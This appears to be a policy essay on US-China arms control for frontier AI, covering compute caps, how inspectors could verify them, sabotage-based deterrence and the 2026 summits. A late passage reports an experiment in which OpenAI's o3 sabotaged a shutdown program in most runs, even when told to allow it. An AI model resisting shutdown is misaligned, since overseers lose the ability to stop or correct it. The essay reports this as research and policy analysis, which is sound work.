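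An alert channel lets one government tell the other that an AI system has malfunctioned, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank while carrying out some other task, Washington could tell Beijing within the hour that it was an accident. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages took hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. Reporting an accident means admitting a weakness, but it doesn't require a government to stop doing anything.

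Governments could also compare how they test models before release. But even if both sides used the same test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, neither would have to hold back a model that failed it.

A cap on training compute would limit how many calculations anyone could use to train a model. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the cap at 10^24 calculations. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The treaty would require owners to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored data centres. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at best and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the cap.

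The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The draft would therefore stop companies from training models comparable to their current ones, although people could keep using existing models. A higher cap would restrict companies less. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving it.

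Others want an outright ban. In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. The statement includes no way to recognise superintelligence before somebody builds it, which is why the treaty drafters count chips instead.

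### How inspectors would check a cap

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) breaks verification into finding the chips, setting aside those that could not support a large training run, and showing that the rest are not being used for one.

Inspectors could start the first step immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips. Chips could also report their own location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

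Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. If the cap were 10^25 operations, a data centre with 100,000 H100s working together would reach it in a little over two days, or about 0.6 per cent of a year. An inspector who could account for 99 per cent of the centre's time over the year could still miss a violation.

One method is to make the owner record every job and then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the records were false, rerunning 300 jobs would catch at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. But the reruns need a data centre that neither government could spy on or tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

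Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. This would let the chips serve customers but keep them from efficiently training a large model together, without inspectors reading the owner's code.

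A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor would compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. This resembles the sensor that helped make the 1987 missile treaty acceptable. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of work.

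Without such devices, inspectors who reran a training job would see the code and data that companies guard most closely. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects some states to refuse access to military data centres and classified research programmes. A rival could use even a list of sites to choose targets, and Coe and Vaynman found that this kind of exposure makes states refuse inspections.

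A fixed cap on compute would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations today and the cap is 10^25, the hundredfold margin would last just over four years at threefold annual progress and about 13 months at sixtyfold. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly.

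Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements soon if they really wanted to, though they concede that most methods need years of development. Much of this literature comes from people at MIRI, who have reason to present a cap as workable. Their method of substituting physical access for missing technology makes sense, but physical access is the concession rivals are least willing to make.

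### The argument that racing defeats itself

In November 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the best reasons for a race to build such AI are also reasons to avoid it.

They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The case for racing rests on these two assumptions.

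If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rival failed to grasp what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race. The first condition contradicts the assumptions, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third means that victory is uncertain. AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold more power than a democracy could check.

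Katzke and Futerman infer that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than the more familiar prisoner's dilemma. The two dilemmas differ in what each side most wants. These illustrative numbers show how one state might value each outcome.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: restrain | 4 | 1 |
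| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on the probability p that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half, and verification helps by raising p.

The argument holds only for people who accept both assumptions. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and army gradually has no reason to fear a decisive weapon, and may again face the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that in 2024 most American politicians wanted a general technological lead and were not planning a race to superintelligence.

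Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking compliance, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe use the same two tests and place AI in the "dead zone" where arms control fails. Katzke and Futerman may be right about a secret government project. But American companies build the most advanced models for sale, so a training run that exceeded an agreed limit could look like ordinary product development.

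Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose the race. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case an American push to get there first could prompt China to compete. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring less advantage, and states would be less tempted to attack a rival's project.

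### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed tracking AI chips like uranium, expect rivals to restrain one another even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and covertly spoiling a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort.

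This gives even the leader a selfish reason to accept a limit, because a project that others are likely to sabotage has a lower U in the condition r × D > U + M. An agreed cap would let everyone avoid the sabotage.

But saboteurs have to know when to strike, and that is harder to judge with AI than with a missile launch, because AI improves in steps and no single step clearly marks a bid for dominance. An attack would also leave the researchers and their methods intact, so it would only delay the program. The threat works mostly against whichever state is ahead, since a state that is behind has more reason to use sabotage and less to lose if others do the same.

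Katzke and Futerman predict much the same behaviour from a frightened rival, but they regard it as the main way a race could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of that behaviour will keep the peace. A government that expects sabotage would also want to hide its data centres, which would make a cap harder for inspectors to check.

### Acting before it is too late

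Barnett worries that governments will want a limit only after they can no longer impose one. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The model's owner could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive.

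He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including states refusing inspection and AI companies gaining too much influence. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Barnett thinks governments could keep the option open at relatively small cost if they acted soon. Tracking chips is the most promising place to start. Washington already wants to track chips to keep them from China, so it might build much of what a cap would require without intending to adopt one. But a tracking system that one rival runs against the other is hard to turn into a shared one, and governments that expect a cap may stockpile chips beforehand.

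Governments would also want to know how a cap would end. Finke reviewed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate accord and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. Members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

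A treaty that is easy to leave is easier to sign but less reassuring. Four months' notice is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison, and two months shorter than the United States gave before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government could prepare data centres for permitted work, give notice, and start a forbidden training run 120 days later. Finke sees a similar problem with a fixed-term limit, since companies that expect it to lapse could spend its last months getting ready.

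### Why the laggard may want a cap more

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think a treaty would simply help China. Their first reason is that American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union as earlier examples of cheating.

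The Soviet Union kept a secret germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, which supports those who expect states to cheat on an AI cap, since a cap would be about as tempting to break. But Moscow mostly kept to the missile treaties of the 1970s, which American satellites could check. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can check a cap, which Dodge and Hochberg consider almost impossible. They say the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein with "no inspectable change in inventory".

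That objection is strong against a rule about how people use AI, but weaker against a cap on training, which is measured in chips and the time they run. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips and remote access to them, which also depends on knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such gaps would weaken their own policy as well as a cap.

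Their second reason is that China is behind and would gain by slowing the leader. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries had to stop at the same ceiling, Chinese companies would reach it roughly seven months after American ones, and both could then train models of the same size. The United States would keep any advantage in methods but lose much of the benefit of owning more chips.

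Under a cap, the United States would therefore give up models it could build soon, while China would give up models it could build only later. China's D would also include the danger of American dominance, which a cap would reduce. A cap could therefore satisfy the condition for Beijing long before it did for Washington.

The United States could instead demand unequal limits, like the 1922 ratios that kept the British and American fleets larger than Japan's. But a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a permanently lower limit. In Stafford and Trager's model, a country close behind the leader would rather try to win than accept a deal.

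Nobody has tested whether China wants a cap. Its July 2025 action plan and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization call for international cooperation and shared technology, but neither would obviously limit Chinese training. Dodge and Hochberg read these proposals as a way for China to set the rules and get technology faster. On that plausible reading, the proposals are evidence that Beijing wants influence, but only weak evidence that it wants restraint.

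American companies face the same pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In late November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so r is close to zero for one company acting alone.

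### The September summit in Washington

On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. This made it easier to accept because neither side had to bargain over its most valuable advantage.

Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), it was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". He seems to have meant that he wanted no new rules, though taken literally this would be a freeze. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay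 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi's statement is compatible with a cap but doesn't commit China to one. Hardly any government or company would say it wants AI outside human control. The statement let Xi appear more responsible than Trump without giving anything up.

The governments agreed on the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, but not on what to call the subject. The White House said that both sides would use "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls it AI throughout. The White House promised another exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised one "in" November. CBS News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, which may do as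 much as the AI channel to prevent an accident from turning into a war.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a tool of competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The channel fits this explanation well because it reduces the risk of a misunderstanding, which both governments fear, without restricting their competition.

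### What November added

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The meeting on 19 November instead produced the loose understanding about human involvement in major military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two countries planned to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November, and neither government is known to have published a testing method or a threshold for alerts.

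The commercial rivalry continued alongside the diplomacy. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American curbs on AI chips would test the improved relationship.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

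The Paris Call goes little further than what Washington and Beijing had already discussed with each other, so strict terms are unlikely to be why neither signed. They may prefer to deal with each other directly. Both governments also declined to sign the February declaration on military AI, which was just as mild.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is ambitious, because countries in the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty. Independent oversight is the harder demand, because inspectors would need access to companies that neither government has opened to the other.

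### What could change their minds

Finke assumes that governments negotiating a cap would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and within a year of the crisis he signed both the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Trump and Xi have had no comparable scare. ABC News quotes an Anthropic safety researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. If the two presidents believed anything like this, D would be very large and even an imperfect cap would be very valuable.

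An accident could persuade them, but only if both governments believed the same account of it. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on bad meat. A government whose AI had caused a disaster might likewise hide the cause or accuse its rival, and the accusation could speed up the race. The incident channel could help if the two sides used it to share technical evidence promptly.

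A laboratory finding would be safer. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a Californian organisation that studies AI risks, on whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The test was contrived, the model is now old, and the result did not show that anyone had lost control. But if researchers found a dangerous tendency to resist control that grew with a model's abilities and survived every known remedy, scientists in both countries could repeat the experiment on open-weight models. Neither government would then have to trust the other's word.

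The prospects for a deal also depend on how close the two countries are. If Chinese models caught up with American ones, Washington would give up less by accepting a cap, but Beijing might lose interest because it expected to win. A deal may be easiest while the American lead is small enough to worry Washington but large enough to worry Beijing.

Better verification would help whatever the balance, and governments could fund it now without promising to limit anything. Tamper-proof processors or a data centre that both sides trusted would lower M and could also be useful for other agreements. But techniques that make verification harder may advance faster. Developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. If companies could train a dangerous model on groups of chips too small to monitor, even two frightened governments might be unable to verify a limit by counting chips.
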